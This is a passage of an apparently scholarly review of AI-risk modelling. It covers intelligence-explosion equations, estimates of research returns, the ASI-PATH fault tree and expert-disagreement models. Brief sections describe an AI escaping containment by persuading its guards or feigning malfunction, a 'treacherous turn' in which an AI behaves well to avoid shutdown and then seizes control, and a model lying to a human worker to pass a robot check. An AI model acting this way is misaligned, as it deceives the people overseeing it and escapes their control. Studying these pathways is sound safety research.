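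This leaves a large range of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, if an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Someone using the basic equation might wrongly conclude from those first three months that a mathematical singularity was coming. Ord finds it plausible that AI would shorten the generation time to some floor, after which progress would be exponential at machine speed and finally level off.

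Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Companies can improve a model between such runs, and more efficient training could shorten the runs, but nobody knows the limits of either.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Analysts can estimate r from history. If A grew at a steady rate while the number of researchers also grew, the two effects in the growth-rate equation must have cancelled out, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares doubling times with input growth in this way for several areas of software and gets values between 1 and 4. It relies heavily on estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and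 Whitfill, 2025) makes new estimates for three areas of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these figures and adds a new one.

| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
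| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The estimates also share data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

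Davidson and Houlden's figure depends heavily on judgement. They started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to about 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new sizes of hardware to exploit. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 on the assumption that good ideas will be harder to find by 2030. Without the initial doubling, the same adjustments would give a figure near 0.6, and progress would slow down.

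The historical data have a bias that is hard to remove. Computing power and software improved together, so some of the gains that analysts attribute to research may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues say this would make past estimates of r too high for a world where hardware stays fixed. But most estimates leave out progress in later training and in the tools around a model, which could make them too low.

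Even an exact value of r would not determine the pace. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, these values make progress ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas Jones's equation normally has λ at 1 or below because researchers get in one another's way. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but increases the time to a tenfold speedup from about 17 months to about 32.

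### Efficiency and capability

In the basic equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

His own model separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers grows, but they end up waiting for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both, and the lower of the two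 determines the speed.

Tadepalli estimated that AI efficiency, the work done per unit of computing power, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability was harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to better software. He calculated from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. These figures give capability returns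 of 3.45.

He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges consistent with published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The efficiency figure is especially uncertain because he pooled four estimates of annual growth that run from 0.09 to 1.17 on a logarithmic scale. The lowest one alone would put efficiency returns at about 0.1.

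His model also assumes that people will always do some tasks, so it doesn't cover the fully automated research that the basic equation describes. In the model, an AI with better research judgement than any person would count only as more efficient, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive the explosion.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, wanted a test that companies could apply before AI does all the research. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or training compute. They describe each link in the feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. After some rearrangement, acceleration sustains itself if

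(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1.

They estimated the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

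There is almost no direct evidence on this, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. To meet the 15% threshold, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

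However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which the average would not show. Gains of 3.5% per point over the first eight points and 15% per point over the last eight would also compound to a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 10% if the returns to research were 1.5 instead of 1.

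The models also describe accelerations that would be real but short. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. After a spurt, progress would stall until the other process improved. In an experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human labour declined much less.

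### The objection from scarce computing power

In the basic equation, the number of AI researchers can grow without any increase in the chips available for experiments. But AI companies use a lot of computing power to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs.

Davidson and Houlden model research effort as a combination of labour and computing power, L^α C^(1−α). If C is fixed, the effective value of λ falls to λα. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, growth explodes in the basic model, but if α is 0.5 and C is fixed, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, so growth slows.

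That formula also assumes that the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 1. The true value is disputed. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how much research can be done, however many AI researchers there are, and since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress must eventually slow. If it is above 1, a large enough workforce can do without extra chips, and the original condition λ > β applies again.

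In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from changes in their relative prices. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Much of the disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if they do. Experiments might have to grow because small ones may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might learn to do this better.

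Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. These efficiency gains help if companies use them to run more experiments of the same kind. They help much less if companies use them to train more powerful models and every worthwhile experiment has to grow with them, because then both sides of the comparison improve in the same proportion.

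Another reply draws on interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers said they would work only about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests computing power matters less than its share of the budget implies. However, Davidson and Houlden's scenario has 900 times as much labour sharing the same chips, which is far beyond anything those researchers have experienced.

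A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues may be the hardest evidence to reconcile with a software-only explosion. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on increasing computing power. If future gains from algorithms also depend on scale, they will stop once computing power stops growing. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people may have found algorithms suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger, and that an AI working with fixed hardware would have reason to look for different ones.

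### Walsh and Yampolskiy on runaway intelligence

Computer scientists had argued about diminishing returns well before anyone estimated r. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that it would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. Like McDermott, he thought successive gains might shrink, so that intelligence approached a limit. If each gain were half the size of the last, for example, a system would never more than double its intelligence.

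Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered that diminishing returns can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. He is right about the mathematics, but this series passes 10 only after more than 12,000 terms, which would take about a thousand years at one generation a month. By Ord's theorem, improvements of this kind could still produce a mathematical singularity, but only if the generations shortened fast enough.

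Walsh argued that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it, and he thought this was one of his strongest points. For example, deep learning had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. Yampolskiy replied that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, though he conceded that Walsh's point was probably the strongest objection. Walsh's example is now out of date, because AI systems have since designed faster algorithms. His distinction still appears in the middle term of Cunningham and colleagues' model, which measures how much more research a more capable AI produces.

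Walsh's other arguments give less reason to think the danger is limited. He said that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess, that human intelligence is not a special tipping point, and that physics and computational complexity set limits no machine can escape. Yampolskiy answered that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that the limits may be far above human level. A machine also doesn't need to solve unsolvable problems to be superintelligent. In an earlier paper, Yampolskiy had made much the same arguments against a singularity as Walsh, but he still thought one was more likely than Walsh did.

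Walsh also notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the claim depends on how one measures intelligence. Ord finds that taking logarithms does not change whether growth reaches infinity. But some measures can reach infinity harmlessly. For example, if a system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, even if it has learned nothing else.

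### Looking for a singularity in economic data

Economic data offer another test for acceleration, and Hanson's doubling times suggest that growth has sped up over the very long run. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. If that pattern continued, the population would become infinite in a finite time. The pattern fitted much of history but stopped fitting when population growth slowed after the 1960s.

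William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), looked for signs of a new acceleration in economic growth driven by computers. He considered two ways this could happen. Consumers might spend a growing share of their money on products of the fast-improving information sector, raising overall growth towards that sector's rate. Or computers and other capital might replace workers so easily that growth sped up as capital accumulated. In that case, productivity growth should rise and capital should take an increasing share of national income. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share had risen, but slowly, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

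Nordhaus's data come mostly from before the current generation of AI, but more recent figures still show little effect of AI on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. These findings are weaker evidence against a software intelligence explosion than against an economic one, because AI could become much better at improving software inside a few companies before it affected national output. Tests like Nordhaus's might therefore give very little warning.

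### From conditions to probabilities

The models are most useful for finding out which facts matter. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. A company or regulator with a limited budget for measurement would do well to measure efficiency progress first.

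Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation, because the returns may change later. An r of 1.2 today is some evidence for an explosion, but far from proof.

Some modellers give probabilities for the speed of progress. Davidson and Houlden put about 60% on software advances compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% on more than ten years, counting from when AI has fully automated AI research. They add that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted".

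The equations track how efficient or capable AI becomes, so none of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. The curve for A is the same whether the systems obey their developers or deceive them. Some danger would also remain even if r were proven to be below 1. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would still face a decade of AI progress every year.

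## Fault trees and probability models built for a singularity

The growth equations leave out wars, safety research and failures to control AI, any of which could determine whether rapid AI progress ends in catastrophe. A few researchers have built probability models that include these factors.

### The Uncertain Future

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented The Uncertain Future, a website that helped people think about when human-level AI might arrive. Users entered their beliefs as probability distributions for separate factors, such as how long Moore's law would continue, how much computation it would take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other great disruption was. For example, a user who thought Moore's law would most likely last until 2025 also had to say how likely that was and spread the remaining probability over other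 dates.

Each entry box had a list of experts' views beside it. Someone who knew about computers but not nuclear strategy could adopt an expert's figure for war and concentrate on the other entries. Two users who disagreed about AI could compare their entries to find which belief caused the disagreement.

Rayhawk and colleagues then combined the entries in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Their network was *continuous-time*, meaning that a variable can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the state of the others. In such a network, a nuclear war in 2030 could slow hardware progress from that date on, so it would delay AI by less if the hardware was already nearly good enough.

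They built the site because they distrusted the usual ways of forecasting AI. The best-known futurists each concentrated on one future, often confidently, while others were just as confident of a different one. Kurzweil gave dates for the arrival of AI but no probabilities. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that even experts are overconfident in specific scenarios that are easy to picture. Policymakers who rely on such scenarios tend to neglect other possibilities and can be surprised when one of them happens. Extending a historical trend doesn't depend on vivid scenarios, but the trend may break when the conditions behind it change.

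If a story about the future has five independent parts, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the whole story has only about a 17% chance. Rayhawk and colleagues reported a similar result for many users, who found that the future they mainly expected had less than half of their total probability.

Users could change the network's numbers but not its arrows, so they could not add an important cause they thought was missing. Rayhawk and colleagues called the project an early trial with many simplifications. It also dealt with when AI might arrive, which is only part of what a risk analyst needs to know. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, described the risk as depending on whether superintelligence arrives before the measures that would make it safe. If each is equally likely to arrive in 2040,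 2050 or 2060, independently of the other, superintelligence comes first in three of the nine combinations. Barrett and Baum cited The Uncertain Future as a model of when superintelligence might arrive, but found models of safety measures less well developed.

### The six conditions in ASI-PATH

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had already modelled how the catastrophe itself might happen. Their model, ASI-PATH, presented in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), is mainly a fault tree, with the disaster, or "top event", at the top and its possible causes below. Causes joined by an AND gate must all occur to produce the event above them, while any one is enough at an OR gate.

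The top event is a superintelligent AI causing a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction. For this to happen, the AI must have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and it must also act unsafely. Barrett and Baum divided each of these requirements into three, which gives six conditions joined by AND:

1. Superintelligence through an AI takeoff is possible.
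2. People build a "seed AI", one that can start improving itself recursively.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

If any condition is false, this kind of catastrophe does not happen. Several are controversial. Bringsjord doubted the first. Some writers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative on its own, which would make the fifth false. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, by contrast, argued that almost any simple goal could be dangerous. For example, a machine that cared only about winning at chess might hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom argued that nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive strategic advantage.

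ASI-PATH covers only superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement. The simpler tree in the 2017 companion chapter also covers superintelligence that people build directly.

### Branches, gates and interventions

Below the six conditions, the tree shows how each could come about. People could create a seed AI by emulating a whole human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the simulation. They could also design a new kind of AI, such as one with human-level general intelligence, one below human level in most respects but very good at AI research, or one that copies the brain only in part. A partial copy might think in human patterns without having human motives, which could make its goals harder to get right.

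Containment has two parts. Takeoff limits keep the AI from becoming superintelligent, and further containment keeps a superintelligent AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. An AI might escape further containment by persuading its guards to release it or by pretending to malfunction. Barrett and Baum were inconsistent about whether containment fails when either part fails or only when both do. They joined the two failures with "or" in one sentence and restated the point with "and" in the next. If each part has an independent 50% chance of failing, containment fails 75% of the time under OR but 25% under AND. AND fits their definition of containment better, because if takeoff limits work, there is no superintelligence to contain.

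For goal safety, the tree covers three approaches: proving mathematically before launch that the goals will be safe, training the AI towards safe goals during a soft takeoff, and anything else. An approach can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, or an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so this part of the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries at the bottom. Barrett and Baum put an "other" entry on many branches, much as Kaplan and Garrick had proposed for the table of scenarios.

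Barrett and Baum also drew a version of the goal-safety branch based on specific safety measures, but they did not know which gates to use. Developers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training and anything else that might help. If any one kind is enough to make the AI safe, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, so the gate is AND. If all four are necessary, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, so the gate is OR. For example, safe goals may be useless if they change during takeoff. Barrett and Baum were also unsure whether measures taken before takeoff could substitute for measures taken during it. They labelled both gates "AND/OR?" and suggested that analysts could assign a probability to each combination.

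The choice of gates in a fault tree can affect the result more than the probabilities do. Suppose each of the four kinds of measure has a 50% chance of failing, as do measures during takeoff, and all these failures are independent.

| Measures built into the seed AI | Before and during takeoff | Chance of unsafe goals |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four is enough | Success at either stage is enough | 3% |
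| All four are necessary | Success at either stage is enough | 47% |
| Any one of the four is enough | Both stages must succeed | 53% |
| All four are necessary | Both stages must succeed | 97% |

By comparison, with the gates fixed, moving every probability from 40% to 60% never changes the result by more than about 24 percentage points.

The model also contains decision nodes for measures people could take. They could set up review boards for AI research, encourage safety research, enhance human abilities, confine the AI or use some AIs to restrain others. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from each measure to every event it would make more or less likely, because a measure may work better against some events than others. A review board might notice a large project to copy parts of the brain but miss an AI that emerges from networks already in use. Enhanced humans might keep up with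 a soft takeoff but not a hard one, and they might build an unsafe superintelligence themselves.

Barrett and Baum treated every event in the tree as either true or false. They left out probabilities because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They still expected the tree to be useful, for example in choosing which early warning signs to monitor.

The companion chapter describes how analysts could supply the numbers. Barrett and Baum recommended asking AI experts which steps superintelligence requires, and forecasting experts how long such steps usually take, since few people are good at both. They also explained how to calculate the maximum value of better information. As an invented example, suppose an AI project has a 20% chance of being dangerous, banning it would lose 10 units of benefit, and allowing a dangerous project would cause 100 units of harm.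 A regulator who knows only this should ban the project and lose 10 units, because allowing it would cause 20 units of harm on average. If the regulator could first find out whether the project is dangerous, it would ban only a dangerous one and lose 2 units on average. Studying the project is therefore worth at most the difference, 8 units.

The calculation is harder for extinction because nobody agrees on how to value the loss. Published estimates of the value of preventing it range from $600 trillion to infinity. Barrett and Baum proposed avoiding the problem by comparing how much risk each policy removes per dollar. A worldwide halt to superintelligence research might reduce the risk a great deal but cost far more than safety research.

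### Multiplying the six conditions

If the six conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Raising each estimate by 30 percentage points makes the result almost 17 times as large.

The 1.6% figure depends just as heavily on the assumption that the six conditions are independent. The result would be 50% if the conditions always occurred together, and zero if all six never occurred together. A 50% chance for each condition is therefore consistent with any result from zero to 50%.

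Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of being met, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. The overall chance of each condition is still 50%, but the chance of all six is 0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶, or about 13%, which is more than eight times the result under independence.

This is why each step in a chain needs a *conditional* probability, one that assumes the earlier steps have occurred. Conditions can make one another more or less likely. A company careless enough to let containment fail has probably also been careless about its AI's goals. But Barrett and Baum noted that a seed AI built early might take off more slowly and be easier to contain, while leaving people less time to make its goals safe. An early date would then make failed containment less likely but unsafe goals more likely.

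*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that most current models also assume independence, usually without good reason. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But six conditions have 15 possible pairwise correlations and ten have 45, and estimating them can add more uncertainty than it removes. Bayesian networks can represent dependence directly but need many more numbers. A yes-or-no event with six yes-or-no causes needs 64 probabilities, one for each combination of causes.

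The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assumed that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage is not a catastrophe in itself, though they called this position contestable. If a complete loss of human control does count as a catastrophe, only the first three conditions have to hold. At 50% each, the chance is 12.5% instead of 1.6%.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

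Yudkowsky has argued that people should not make estimates this way at all. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the probability on prediction markets was 75%.

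*Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference website Arbital, gives several reasons why such chains go wrong. Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so listing more stages can make almost anything look improbable, which tempts motivated sceptics to list more.

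The gap between 25% and 75% after four stages suggests that Silver had not allowed for what success in those stages would reveal. It is stronger evidence against his 2% estimate than Trump's victory, which does not prove the estimate wrong because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so a chain of any length gives the right answer if its conditional probabilities are right. Splitting an 81% step into two 90% steps changes nothing, but if the analyst cautiously puts each half at 80%, the step falls to 64%.

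In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind to estimate a more than 10% chance that AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He acknowledged that the number of premises could affect the result, and he regarded such an estimate as a lower bound because a catastrophe could also happen without all of the premises being true.

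OR gates produce the opposite bias. An event with six independent routes, each with a 10% chance, has a 47% chance of happening. ASI-PATH lists ten possible failures for each approach to goal safety. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, at least one occurs 65% of the time. Analysts can therefore make a disaster look more likely by listing more routes to it, or less likely by listing more requirements for it. Positive correlation also has the opposite effect under an OR gate, lowering the probability instead of raising it. If the ten failures always occurred together, the 65% would fall to 10%.

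Whether a particular tree's estimates are too high or too low therefore depends on its mix of gates and on what it leaves out. Jackson and colleagues note that many models cover only some possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. That makes these models more useful for comparing safety measures than for certifying that a system is safe enough.

### The dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel

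Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) first put numbers into their ASI-PATH model in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They applied it to a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had criticised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and matched three of the disagreements to one each of the model's six conditions.

On containment, Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about whether people would notice in time that an AI had bad values. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because it understands that people would otherwise reprogram it or shut it down, then seizes control once it is strong enough. Goertzel thought that an AI still below human level would be a poor liar, and would do something people disliked before it learned both that they disliked it and how to hide it. Baum and colleagues named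 this the "sordid stumble".

Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom thought it was very hard, because human values are complex and it is easier to build a machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand. Goertzel, drawing on work by Kaj Sotala, accepted that values are harder to learn than most concepts, but pointed out that AI was getting better at learning complex things.

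Finally, Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about whether an AI with bad values might acquire better ones. Bostrom expected it to protect its present goals, since a future self with different goals would not pursue them. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice, but admitted that these might be abstract enough to permit things people today would find abhorrent.

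Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and then weighted the positions by how convincing they found them.

| Condition | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

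They set the other three conditions to 100%. The weighted averages of the rows are 51%, 55% and 90.5%, and multiplying these gives a risk of about 25%. The risk is 26% with equal weights, 51% using only Bostrom's positions, and 10% using only Goertzel's.

Baum and colleagues remarked that even a 10% chance of a major catastrophe could justify extensive regulation, and that Bostrom and Goertzel therefore seem to agree that the risk is large. But Baum and colleagues chose the figures themselves after reading the two men's arguments. They said they did this with little effort and mainly as an illustration. The apparent agreement may reflect how they translated words into numbers more than what Bostrom and Goertzel believe.

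Setting three conditions to 100% also raises the result. Baum and colleagues thought superintelligence was probably possible and probably could not be deterred, but they were far from sure that anyone would build a seed AI. Setting that last condition to 50% would cut the total from 25% to about 13%. They warned that the true figure could be several orders of magnitude lower, and that Bostrom and Goertzel might both be wrong.

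Their averaging also assumes independence, because averaging each row before multiplying allows Bostrom to be right about containment while Goertzel is right about values. If instead one of them is right about everything, and each is equally likely to be, the risk is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31% rather than 26%. The companion chapter had warned against merging the views of experts whose basic assumptions differ, because a single average hides why they disagree.

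Some of the weights are now out of date. Baum and colleagues favoured the sordid stumble partly because the AI of 2017 could recognise faces but was far from able to outwit people by lying. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) cites tests in which language models deceived people or other players, with more advanced models doing it better. In a frequently cited case, a model claimed to have a vision impairment so that a human worker would solve a test meant to keep out robots. Such cases are evidence that AI can deceive before it can take over the world, as Bostrom feared. But people did catch the model lying, which is roughly what Goertzel predicted. Carlsmith, however, expects more capable systems to get better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect, so failures might become rarer without the systems becoming any safer.

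Reversing the weights on the containment dispute raises the total risk only from 25% to 29%, because Baum and colleagues had put the two positions just ten percentage points apart. Reversing the weights on whether people can make an AI's goals safe raises it to 35%, and reversing them on whether an AI would improve its own goals lowers it to 15%. On these numbers, a researcher who wanted to settle the size of the risk would start with the last two questions.

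### How tightly to confine an AI

Baum and colleagues also used the model to examine the effects of *confinement*, which means restricting an AI so that it can't exchange unauthorised information with the outside world. For example, developers could disconnect the AI from the internet and surround it with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Confinement should make containment less likely to fail. But an AI may need contact with people to learn what they value, so strong confinement could make human attempts to give it safe goals more likely to fail.

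Suppose unsafe goals and containment failure each have a 50% chance, so the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If confinement cuts the chance of containment failure to 40%, it lowers the overall risk only if the chance of unsafe goals stays below 62.5%, because 0.4 × 0.625 is also 25%.

Bostrom had suggested a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated, apart from one carefully vetted channel of communication. Goertzel had instead favoured an open project, because he thought an AI that dealt with many people while improving itself would be less likely to go astray. In the model's terms, Bostrom was more worried about containment and Goertzel about goals.

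Baum and colleagues found that how strong the confinement should be depends on the balance between these two effects, but they did not estimate either one. They suggested putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement, so that the AI could learn human values without outside contact. If that worked, strong confinement might be the better choice. This result is more useful than the 25%, because even developers who don't know the chance of a catastrophe could test how much an isolated AI learns about human values.

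### A forecast without probabilities, and later models

*Super-forecasting the 'technological singularity' risks from artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2022) is about cyberattacks and defences against them, despite its title, and gives no estimate of singularity risk. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of assigning probabilities to future events, but the paper describes no panel of them. It combines a short literature review, a comparison of Google searches for AI and cybersecurity, and predictions about computer security. Several predictions concern what companies would do in 2021, although the paper came out in June 2022. Radanliev and colleagues also wanted to reduce the probability of a singularity while calling it seemingly inevitable, which is contradictory because the probability of an inevitable event cannot be reduced.

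Detailed models of a sudden AI takeover remain rare. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people who work on sudden loss of control have focused more on preventing or aligning superintelligence than on concrete scenarios and risk models. Most recent efforts to quantify AI risk deal with nearer-term dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

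Baum moved away from the six-step chain in his 2024 assessment of language models. He listed six capabilities that might allow a takeover: intelligence amplification, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. His formula multiplies the probability that an AI is able to take over by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. The first probability depends on all six capabilities together. Because they support one another, Baum did not multiply them. For example, an AI that manipulates people well can trick them into revealing passwords, and one that earns money can pay for research. He put no numbers in the formula and judged that the models of the time fell well short of being able to take over, mainly because they planned badly. AI agents have since become far better at long tasks, so his judgement no longer describes the best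 systems.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to using a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors for every kind of AI catastrophe. If autonomy is one of the factors, a system with almost no autonomy scores close to zero, even though a person could use it to do enormous harm. They examine autonomous AI, human misuse, organisational failures and competitive pressure as separate pathways that can interact. For each, they ask what could stop the harm from spreading and whether people could recover. They also include a gradual pathway, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. That pathway needs no seed AI or sudden takeoff, so it would not appear in ASI-PATH. They give no probability of extinction.

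## Safety-engineering methods applied to advanced AI

Barrett and Baum took the fault tree from nuclear engineering but did not assign probabilities to its events. Nuclear engineers could do so because pumps and valves fail often enough to estimate failure rates. Since 2025, several groups have tried to adapt the engineers' methods to AI, which has no record of catastrophic failures and changes every few months.

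### How nuclear engineers got their numbers

Probabilistic risk assessment gained prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme, but its landmark study was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which examined nuclear power. Jackson and colleagues describe this study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. Its analysts had no meltdowns to count, so they estimated the probability of one from the frequencies of smaller failures that could lead to it.

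An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Fault trees provide the probability of each branch. In a hypothetical plant, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency pumps fail to start one time in 100, and the backup supply fails one time in ten when the pumps have failed. This sequence has a probability of one in a million per year. Analysts can estimate that probability even if no one has ever observed the sequence, because each figure can come from tests and maintenance records.

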